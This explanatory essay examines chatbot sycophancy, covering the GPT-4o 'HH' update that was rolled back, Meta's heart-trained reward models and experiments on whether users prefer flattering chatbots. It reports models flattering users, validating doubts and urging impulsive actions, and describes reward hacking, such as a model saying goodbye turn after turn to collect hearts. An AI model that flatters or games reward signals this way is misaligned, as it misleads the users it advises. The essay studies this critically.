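# What users choose and what they would endorse on reflection as standards for judging demand for chatbots

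## What do retention and ratings record about a chatbot's users?

The companies behind popular chatbots revise them often. To learn whether a revision is an improvement, they track whether users click the thumbs-up under a reply, which of two replies they pick, how long they stay, whether they come back, and whether they keep paying. Economists would call this reading users' revealed preferences, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. That inference works well enough for many businesses, but it is less reliable for chatbots because people may also respond well to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts warrant. A company that follows its users' responses closely can unintentionally produce a flattering model, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did in April 2025.

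### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, explains that engineers had prepared a batch of changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a new reward signal, a source of scores during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

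OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. But some of the experts who judged the model's behaviour by talking to it at length said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it could not quantify their complaint. It relied on the favourable results and released the model despite the experts' concerns.

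OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company concluded that launching had been "the wrong call".

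Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions for its April 2025 update of ChatGPT and released one known internally as HH. Four employees said that HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had contracted an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the April update, remembers that step as controversial because OpenAI was still largely a research organisation. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

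The newspaper's account and the company's differ in places. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but they leave different impressions of how much the decision-makers could have known. OpenAI's post-mortem also lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but does not mention that HH had raised daily returns. OpenAI described the model it restored as more balanced. The reporters identify that model as GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also implicitly criticised when he called "the last couple of" updates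 too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Neither account explains why the people in the A/B test liked HH but the most vocal users hated it within two days of the full release. An A/B result is an average, so a model can please most people slightly and still repel a minority who post about it. Or people who enjoyed each compliment may have come to dislike the flattery once they had seen enough of it, or had seen it in other people's screenshots. OpenAI published no figures that would separate these explanations, and experiments are a better guide than one botched release to whether people in general prefer flattery. The company's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI seems to have based its verdict on the launch on that standard at least as much as on evidence that most users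 had changed their minds.

A test for sycophancy would have helped, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022. The difficulty is deciding what to count. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) instead defines it by the content of replies. Its main measure is whether a chatbot gives more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. For two further measures, another language model scores each transcript from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement with the user's stated position. By both of these, chatbots with no special instructions were sycophantic on average across the study's 30 tasks. None of the three measures accounts for whether the user was right. An honest adviser would also give mostly supporting considerations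 to a user whose initial leaning was sound, so these measures are more reliable for detecting agreement than for detecting unwarranted agreement.

### How clicks change a model

User feedback can affect a chatbot at two points: while engineers are training it, and when managers decide whether to release it.

In the training OpenAI describes, engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, score them, and adjust the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much weight each signal gets shapes the final model.

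Users aren't present to rate the responses a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta AI, an assistant whose users can press on a reply to attach a heart. They do this for about one message in a thousand. The team collected a million examples, raised the proportion of hearted replies to 10% so that the reward model would have enough to learn from, and trained it to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. The team treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, so an answer that solved the user's problem but got no reaction counted the same as a bad one.

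The team then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 on predicted hearts raised it by 28%. Since the starting rate was 0.1%, a rise of 28% is about three extra hearts per ten thousand messages. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the 0.1 weight and 16% with the 0.3 weight.

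Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and included more goodbyes. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have earned a heart. As the weight on hearts increased, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model learns a feature that raises its score without the quality the score was supposed to measure.

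Release decisions work differently. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, set out the procedure for another Meta product, the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Typically a tenth of the traffic goes to the new model and a tenth to the current one, and after a week the team compares two numbers. Engagement breadth is the proportion of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Engagement depth is the total amount of use, averaged over only those who used the product at all. For each, the team reports a lift:

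lift (%) = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1)

Suppose the periods are days. If people with the current model use it on an average of 2 days in 7, and people with the new one on 2.1, the lift in breadth is 5%. Of eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch, seven raised engagement, the best of them by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The depth figure can mislead because it excludes anyone who stayed away all week. If a new model caused the lightest users to leave, average depth would rise even though nobody was talking to it more than before.

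The eighth model, version 12, is a useful comparison with HH. Meta's reward model, trained on user traffic, had scored its replies higher than its predecessor's an unusually high 70.7% of the time. In the live A/B test, breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9%, which showed that the training scores had overrated the model. OpenAI's A/B test gave no such warning, perhaps partly because it was not independent of the training. The update was trained with a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company used the same kind of clicks, among other measures, to judge it. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up would be expected to do well on such a test.

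A/B tests can push a chatbot towards flattery even when its training uses no user feedback. A company that keeps only the versions that raise retention or ratings is selecting for whatever raises them. Each release adds only one decision to keep or drop a version, so the pressure is weak, but it accumulates over many releases.

### Five signals and their gaps

The clicks, choices and habits that companies track come from different people at different moments.

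| Signal | Who gives it, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The few users who bother to click, during a conversation or just after it | Everyone who did not click; whether the advice worked |
| Side-by-side choice | A user or paid annotator looking at two replies to the same message | Whether either reply was any good; later effects |
| Session length | Every user, without meaning to, while the conversation lasts | Whether they stayed out of interest, need or frustration |
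| Return rate | Every user, by coming back or not, a day to some weeks later | Why they came back; what they would otherwise have done |
| Renewal of a subscription | Paying users, when a payment falls due, often by doing nothing | Everyone who uses the product free; whether the payer made a decision |

Thumbs are the most direct of these signals because users intend them as feedback, but it matters a good deal when people click. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a reward model learns to favour long answers over questions. Models that Han and colleagues trained on hearts similarly asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Nie and colleagues also found that thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, when users say thank you and good night, and they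 connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI ran into. After these findings and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues did not train directly on such signals and used them only to help choose among candidate replies.

Side-by-side choices avoid some of this, because both replies answer the same message at the same point in the conversation. To turn the choices into scores, Nie and colleagues use a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

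P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that prediction, so the method can rank two replies but can't establish that either was worth having. People also disagree about the ranking. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which reply was more engaging. On pairs where all three agreed, training the reward model raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71%. Against the label of one annotator picked at random, accuracy stayed close to 60% with or without training. Companies still care about winning such comparisons. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of leaderboards like LM Arena, which ranks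 models by users' choices between two outputs.

Session length is the hardest to interpret. A long conversation may be absorbing, or it may be the user's fourth attempt to get a formula right. Session length can also conflict with ratings. The team that disliked HH found it too eager to keep the conversation going, whereas Meta's heart-trained models tended to cut conversations short. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, says the company doesn't measure success by time spent and cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for.

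The same statement defends return rates on the grounds that people who come back daily, weekly or monthly must be finding ChatGPT useful. This is a better argument than the one for thumbs, because returning users have had some chance to find out whether the last answer was any good, and coming back takes time they could have spent elsewhere. Ratings do predict retention to some extent. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the percentage of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after controlling for how heavily the person had used the assistant that day. But this is a correlation among users, and people who already like a chatbot may well both give more hearts and return more.

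HH poses a problem for the defence of return rates. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were right, HH had also done well on daily returns, so switching from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to return rates would not have stopped it. Measuring returns over a longer period might have, but the A/B tests that OpenAI and Meta describe are not designed for that, and Meta's last a week. OpenAI's commercial interest in returns also continued. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

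Renewal is often the least deliberate signal, though it looks like the most solid because money changes hands. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment-card records to study what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. The old payment details stop working, so the customer has to renew actively or let the subscription go. In those months cancellations were much higher for all ten services in the study. The economists estimate that inattention or the bother of cancelling roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average, for a given set of initial subscribers. That would mean about half the money comes from people who would have left if leaving took no thought or effort. This average need not hold for chatbots. Someone who pays for one and uses it every morning has not forgotten about it, so a company learns more from payment and use together than from renewals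 alone.

### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Someone opens a large bag of crisps in front of the television. The first handful is delicious. Halfway down the bag, they no longer enjoy the taste but keep eating. The next morning, they think it over and wish they had stopped at a small bowl. Psychologists use the word wanting for the motivation to seek or continue something, which kept this person eating. Liking is the pleasure of an experience while it lasts, and it faded before the bag was empty. Endorsement is approval of one's own choice or desire after considering it, which this person withholds.

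Return rates and session length come closest to measuring wanting. Thumbs and side-by-side choices are closer to measuring liking, although a thumbs-up may also be politeness or a judgement that the answer was correct. None of the five signals measures endorsement. A company can hope to infer it from wanting and liking, which is reasonable for much of what people do with chatbots. A person who comes back every week for help with a spreadsheet probably wants the help, likes getting it and would defend the habit if asked. The inference is less reliable when people come for company, reassurance or praise. In Meta's live test, training on hearts had the most effect on these kinds of use, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

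A person actually gives or withholds endorsement. Their reflective interest is what they would want for themselves after informed, unhurried thought, whether or not they ever do that thinking. Accounts of reflective interest differ on, among other things, how much information the person should have and who judges what they would conclude.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that test users came back to HH and preferred its responses. If that is enough to count as demand, OpenAI withdrew something its customers wanted. Some users felt much the same that August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and they said they had lost a friend. But one of HH's first responses after its release, to a user asking in mockery, was that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. A person with savings to invest might enjoy hearing that and come back the next day for more. The A/B test would have recorded both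 reactions in the model's favour, without anyone asking whether the person wanted to be getting that advice.

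## Do people prefer chatbots that flatter them?

The A/B test of HH compared two models that differed in several ways, so it could not show how much of HH's appeal came from flattery. Experimenters can isolate flattery by instructing one underlying model to agree with some participants and not with others, then asking everyone the same questions. In three recent research projects that did this, people talking about their own lives preferred the agreeable version. A fourth, on economic decisions, found a slight preference for the other version. Much of the difference in results comes from the alternative each team used, which ranged from a chatbot that condemned the user to an ordinary one that already flatters.

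### Taking the user's side or condemning them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the people who consult them. They sent 11,587 queries to 11 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted the replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did. The queries included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly, all chosen because the vote had gone against the poster. The models still sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

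The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

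| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Perceived quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
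| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Every effect was smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. Even there, people with the agreeable chatbot said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A warm, informal style did not reliably change perceived quality or the intention to return, so participants seem to have cared more about the verdict than the tone. Some also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Among them, 75% of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had backed them.

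However, the chatbot used for comparison was hard to like. Tappin's mid-2026 essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, quotes its instructions from one experiment, which were to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, participants often took them as tacit approval. So the experiments show, unsurprisingly, that people would rather consult a chatbot that takes their side than one that tells them they were wrong. For the same reason, it is unclear how much of the effect on apologies came from agreement making people less contrite and how much from condemnation making them more so.

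Many participants did not see the agreeable model as agreeable, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that participants in another set of experiments also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who returns to a chatbot because it seems impartial hasn't really chosen flattery.

### A free choice among three chatbots

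*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, comparing versions of GPT-4o that had the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic version supported the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models drift towards agreement, the researchers added a second pass to remove any remaining validating phrases from the neutral replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging version, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

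The last study tested preference most directly. Each of 500 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then exchanged three rounds of messages with each version, knowing them only as Models A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third it would have got if people had picked at random. The other 227 people chose one of the other two versions.

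People who picked the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often said theirs had given the most objective advice. Comparing all three chatbots may have made it easier for participants to tell flattery from impartiality than it was in the Science experiments, where each participant used only one.

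Feeling understood is not what people say they mainly want from a chatbot. In the first study, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support, half of them thinking of someone close to them and half of an AI. The researchers express such differences as Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

People valued emotional support much more from someone close than from an AI (d = 0.77), and likewise recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Practical advice and new perspectives showed no clear difference. But when 391 other people talked to a chatbot in the second study, the sycophantic version did better than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), though not on practical advice. The simplest interpretation is that people liked something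 in the conversation that they had not thought to ask for.

Flattery may have a drawback. In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (d = 0.26).

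In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning each to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, mostly about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version consistently felt better after talking to it, found it more helpful and felt more understood, and their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

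They were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social contact, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for people with the neutral version (d = 0.20), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers attribute part of the difference to a comparison participants may have made between the AI and other people. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from a measure the team had registered as exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

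### An experiment that points the other way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, is the main evidence against a general appetite for flattery. About 1,500 people, recruited to resemble American adults in age, gender and race, each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, or deciding how much of a sum to invest in a fund. Most tasks had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked for a few minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. The baseline chatbot imitated products like ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

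If flattery entrenches people, a chat should drive those with opposite leanings further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between them:

polarisation = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

Some people leaned up, towards the higher option, such as giving the stranger a substantial amount, and others leaned down. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the baseline model, people who had leaned up came down by 0.113 and people who had leaned down went up by 0.103, so the gap narrowed by 0.216, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap narrowed by a statistically negligible 0.033. Of 249 researchers whom the economists surveyed,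 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart.

Sycophancy did have an effect in the expected direction, but something else in the conversations outweighed it, most likely information. A chatbot that mostly agrees may still mention a point the user had overlooked, and a person leaning one way has probably overlooked more points on the other side. Moving away from a first leaning isn't necessarily an improvement, but on tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot.

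After each chat, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it had been, and said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. The economists honoured one such choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so the answer could affect which chatbot they got. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, from an average of about 65%, though this last difference is only weakly significant. The underlying model mattered more. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than the older GPT-4o for usefulness and 0.12 higher for enjoyment, and participants were about five percentage points more likely to choose it again.

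These effects of sycophancy are tiny. They suggest that a company can't always please its users more by adding flattery, but they don't show that people dislike it.

### What flattery was up against

The baseline chatbot already agreed with and flattered its users, so Conlon and Schwardmann were testing the effect of even more agreement and flattery. Their extra-sycophantic version favoured the user's leaning more than any of the 54 other models they checked. They suggest that companies may already have found the amount of validation that users like best.

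The published results fit a pattern in which people's liking rises as chatbots range from harshly critical through neutral to flattering, then levels off or dips near the flattering extreme. Under this pattern, experiments that compared a flattering chatbot with a critical or neutral one would find a preference for flattery. Experiments that compared an ordinary, fairly flattering chatbot with an extremely flattering one would find no preference or a slight preference for the ordinary one. This pattern is an interpretation, and where liking peaks is a guess, because no one has placed all these chatbots on a common scale.

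The topic could also explain the difference. Someone forecasting a company's earnings for a bonus has good reason to want the right answer and little pride at stake, while someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want most to hear that they behaved well. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference between moral and non-moral tasks in how chats affected decisions, but even their moral tasks mostly involved strangers and small sums. They say that flattery may work differently where identity or ego is involved.

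An experiment by the psychologists Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, helps separate the two explanations because it combined a personal topic with an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026) describes the study in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"). Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

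People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. With the challenging chatbot, they felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. If people always wanted more flattery on personal topics, they should have preferred the validating chatbot to the default, but they did not. This favours the comparison over the topic as the explanation. The inference is tentative because Lee reports the direction of the differences but not their size, and the default model may already be so validating on relationship problems that the two chatbots hardly differed.

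None of the experiments measured whether people came back voluntarily. Hall and Hart asked people whether they would, as did Cheng and colleagues. In the three-week trial, participants did come back, but the researchers paid them for their time and added a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. Their return rate is therefore weak evidence of whether they wanted to come back. The A/B tests that companies run remain better evidence of that, despite their other faults.

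According to PsyPost, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but their attitudes grew more extreme mainly because the chatbots gave a one-sided selection of facts. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than agreement did, and that flattering language predicted them least. Designers may therefore be able to keep much of what people enjoy in a sycophantic chatbot while removing what misleads them most.

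### Compared with no chatbot

Tappin's broader criticism of this research is that a flattering chatbot can be worse than a critical one but still better than whatever the user would have done without it. A person who doesn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel may ask a spouse or a friend, and friends also take sides and may flatter more than a chatbot does. The finding that models endorse users 49% more often than people do relies on human judgements from Reddit and advice columns, where the advisers are strangers with no friendship to protect.

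What a chatbot is compared with can change even the direction of a result. Tappin describes an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others, so GPT-3 reduced loneliness more than YouTube did but no more than a stranger did. The experiment did not compare GPT-3 with a friend.

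This objection weakens the claim that flattery is harmful more than it weakens the claim that people like it. Conlon and Schwardmann answer it for decisions, because they compared each chatbot with no chat at all. Ibrahim and colleagues report the drop in social satisfaction relative to the neutral chatbot, so the objection still applies to that finding. Both chatbots may have left people more satisfied than no chatbot would have, or less.

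People can prefer a flattering chatbot to a blunt one and still prefer a human being to both. In the imagined dilemmas, participants who thought a reply came from a person were more willing to return to that adviser, by 0.67 points, than participants who thought the same reply came from an AI. They also trusted the adviser's integrity more, by 1.09 points, which is a larger increase than agreement produced in any of the three experiments. After three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot, people still slightly preferred friends and family for advice.

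### Users who notice the flattery

Outside the laboratory, many people know that their chatbot flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and some 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy. Some users had noticed that every answer opened with praise for the question. Others tested their chatbots, including one who proposed deliberately weak start-up ideas and got support for all of them. People also put the same prompt to rival chatbots, or asked a question twice with opposite slants and saw the answer reverse.

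By the researchers' count, about 9.5% of the discussions were negative about sycophancy and about 10% were positive. These counts can't show how common either view is, because matching words against a list with emotional labels doesn't reliably identify what a post is positive about, and because people who post about chatbots on Reddit aren't typical users. But the posts do show that both views exist among people who have recognised the behaviour. Defenders described it as support through trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and one compared it to the unconditional positive regard that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. One critic had worked on a project believing it would succeed, then realised that the confidence came from ChatGPT's flattery, and gave up. "I can't tell what's real anymore," this user wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase.

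How users deal with flattery affects the signals companies get. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Some users had switched to another chatbot or stopped using AI for personal matters, which a company could in principle see in its retention figures. But one user had learned to skip past the compliments to the answer. Someone like that still returns every day, so they are counted as satisfied with the flattery even though they ignore it.

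People can enjoy flattery even when they notice it. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, quotes a user who says of a chatbot, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". Being wary of flattery doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In the experiment on economic decisions, participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the baseline chatbot's advice much as everyone else did.

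### From choice to interest

A company choosing between a neutral default and a flattering one can treat the vote among Models A, B and C as a fair forecast of what users would prefer for personal advice, at least at first. The flattering default would probably win, but a large minority would be unhappy with it. There is a reasonable case for giving people what they picked. They were adults who had tried the alternatives, and they said they chose the chatbot because it understood them. People choose friends for the same reason, so an outsider would need an argument to call it a bad one.

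But the voters were judging three short conversations. They did not know that three weeks of such conversations might leave them a little less content with the people around them. Some might have chosen differently if they had known, while others would have accepted the risk, particularly those with few people around them. The vote does not distinguish between these groups, because nobody told the participants about the possible effect and asked them to choose again. In the Science experiments, many participants also wrongly believed that the chatbot taking their side was being objective. Learning that it had been instructed to agree could have changed their opinion of it within minutes.

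## When does repeated use fail to show what a person wants?

Repeated use of a chatbot usually suggests that a person wants it, but economists have spent decades studying exceptions to this kind of inference, first with cigarettes and more recently with phones. A long tradition in economics supports the inference itself. Someone who has opened the same chatbot every night for six months has had time to learn what they are getting, while someone who picks one after three short conversations may not know.

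### The case for trusting choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists stop trying to measure satisfaction and work only from what people choose. Someone who takes A when they could have had B reveals that they prefer A. Samuelson's theory requires only that people be consistent, so this person should not take B at another time when A is also available. If someone's choices contain no such contradictions, including cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A, an economist can score the options so that the person always chooses the highest-scoring one available.

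Consumer sovereignty goes beyond describing what people choose and holds that their choices, rather than an expert's opinion of them, should determine what is worth producing. There is a good argument for this. Someone who opens a chatbot at midnight knows how their evening went, what else they could be doing and how much they need the sleep. They bear most of the consequences and make the choice often enough to correct a mistake. A critic who thinks they would be better off with a blunter chatbot knows little of this and loses nothing by being wrong. If someone says they chat too much but never cuts down, then on this argument their continued use is better evidence of what they want than their complaint, because they give up time to keep chatting and give up almost nothing to complain.

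On average, people also put a high price on chatbots when researchers ask. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50. Half would do it for about $11, while 12% turned down even $500. The offers were hypothetical, but the month was to start the next morning, so people were judging their use in advance rather than mid-conversation. Anyone who wanted to be rid of chatbots could have accepted any offer.

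However, the question covered all of a person's use together. Someone could value help with spreadsheets at $200 a month and still wish they had skipped most of their midnight conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" among the effects their estimate leaves out.

Economists can infer what is good for people by their own standards from what they use only if they assume that people know roughly what they are choosing. The participants who mistook a flattering chatbot for an impartial one did not. Economists also have to assume that people rank their options the same way when they plan as when they act, an assumption that models of self-control drop. If it fails, repeated use doesn't solve the problem, because a hundred visits at midnight show what a person prefers at midnight, which may differ from what they would choose when planning.

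### Present bias

People with present bias give extra weight to what happens now, so they drop a plan made in advance when the moment comes. Economists usually describe this with the beta-delta formula, which David Laibson made standard in a 1997 paper. If u is the pleasure or cost that a person experiences on each day, then on day t they value the whole sequence as

value on day t = u(t) + β × [δ × u(t+1) + δ² × u(t+2) + δ³ × u(t+3) + …]

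δ (delta) represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of an experience by the same proportion for each day of delay. β (beta), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of any later experience once, however long the delay. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

Suppose a late-night chat gives someone 10 units of pleasure now and 15 units of discomfort from tiredness tomorrow. They have a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, so they give anything in the future 0.6 of the weight they give the present. At midnight they value the chat at 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1, so they have it. The day before, when the pleasure and the tiredness were both in the future, they valued the same chat at 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3 and wanted to go to bed instead, even though they had the same information.

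Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. For another person, with a δ of 0.6 and no present bias, the chat is again worth 10 − 9 = +1 at midnight, but it was worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 15 = +0.6 the day before. This person cares little about tomorrow, but they approve of the chat at both times. An observer may think them foolish but has no grounds for saying that they don't want the chat.

Even for the first person, most visits may be fine. They approve in advance of any chat that costs less than 10, but when the time comes they will have any that costs less than 16.7, since 0.6 × 16.7 is about 10. They would have a chat that costs 5 and skip one that costs 20, as planned in both cases. They go against their plan only when the cost is between 10 and 16.7. A company's logs record the visits but not the costs, so the logs can't show how many visits fall in that range.

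Such a user asks for help only if they see the problem coming. If they do, they would give up as much as 3 units of value the day before to make the chat impossible. If they wrongly expect to resist, they would give up nothing. Both kinds of user chat every night, so a lack of interest in limits is weak evidence that people are happy with how much they use something.

Calling the midnight choice, rather than the plan, the mistake requires a further argument. When planning, the person is calmer and sees both days from a distance, but isn't feeling the loneliness they feel at midnight. Economists disagree about the rules they have proposed for deciding which choices to discount.

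### Habit

The example treats each night separately, but last month's conversations may affect how much someone wants tonight's. Becker and Murphy (1988) centred *A Theory of Rational Addiction* on this effect. They argued that a person can be strongly addicted to something, meaning that past use greatly increases present use, and still be rational, meaning that they follow a consistent plan to do as well as they can over their whole life. Such a person foresees that smoking today will make tomorrow's cigarette harder to refuse, but smokes because they still prefer the whole future, cravings included, to the alternatives.

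Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write the habit as a stock that each period's use tops up:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

ρ (rho) is the share of the stock, including new use, that survives from one period to the next. Someone with a ρ of 0.5 who starts chatting for an hour a day has a stock of 0.5 after one day, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it levels off at 1. They value another hour more as the stock grows.

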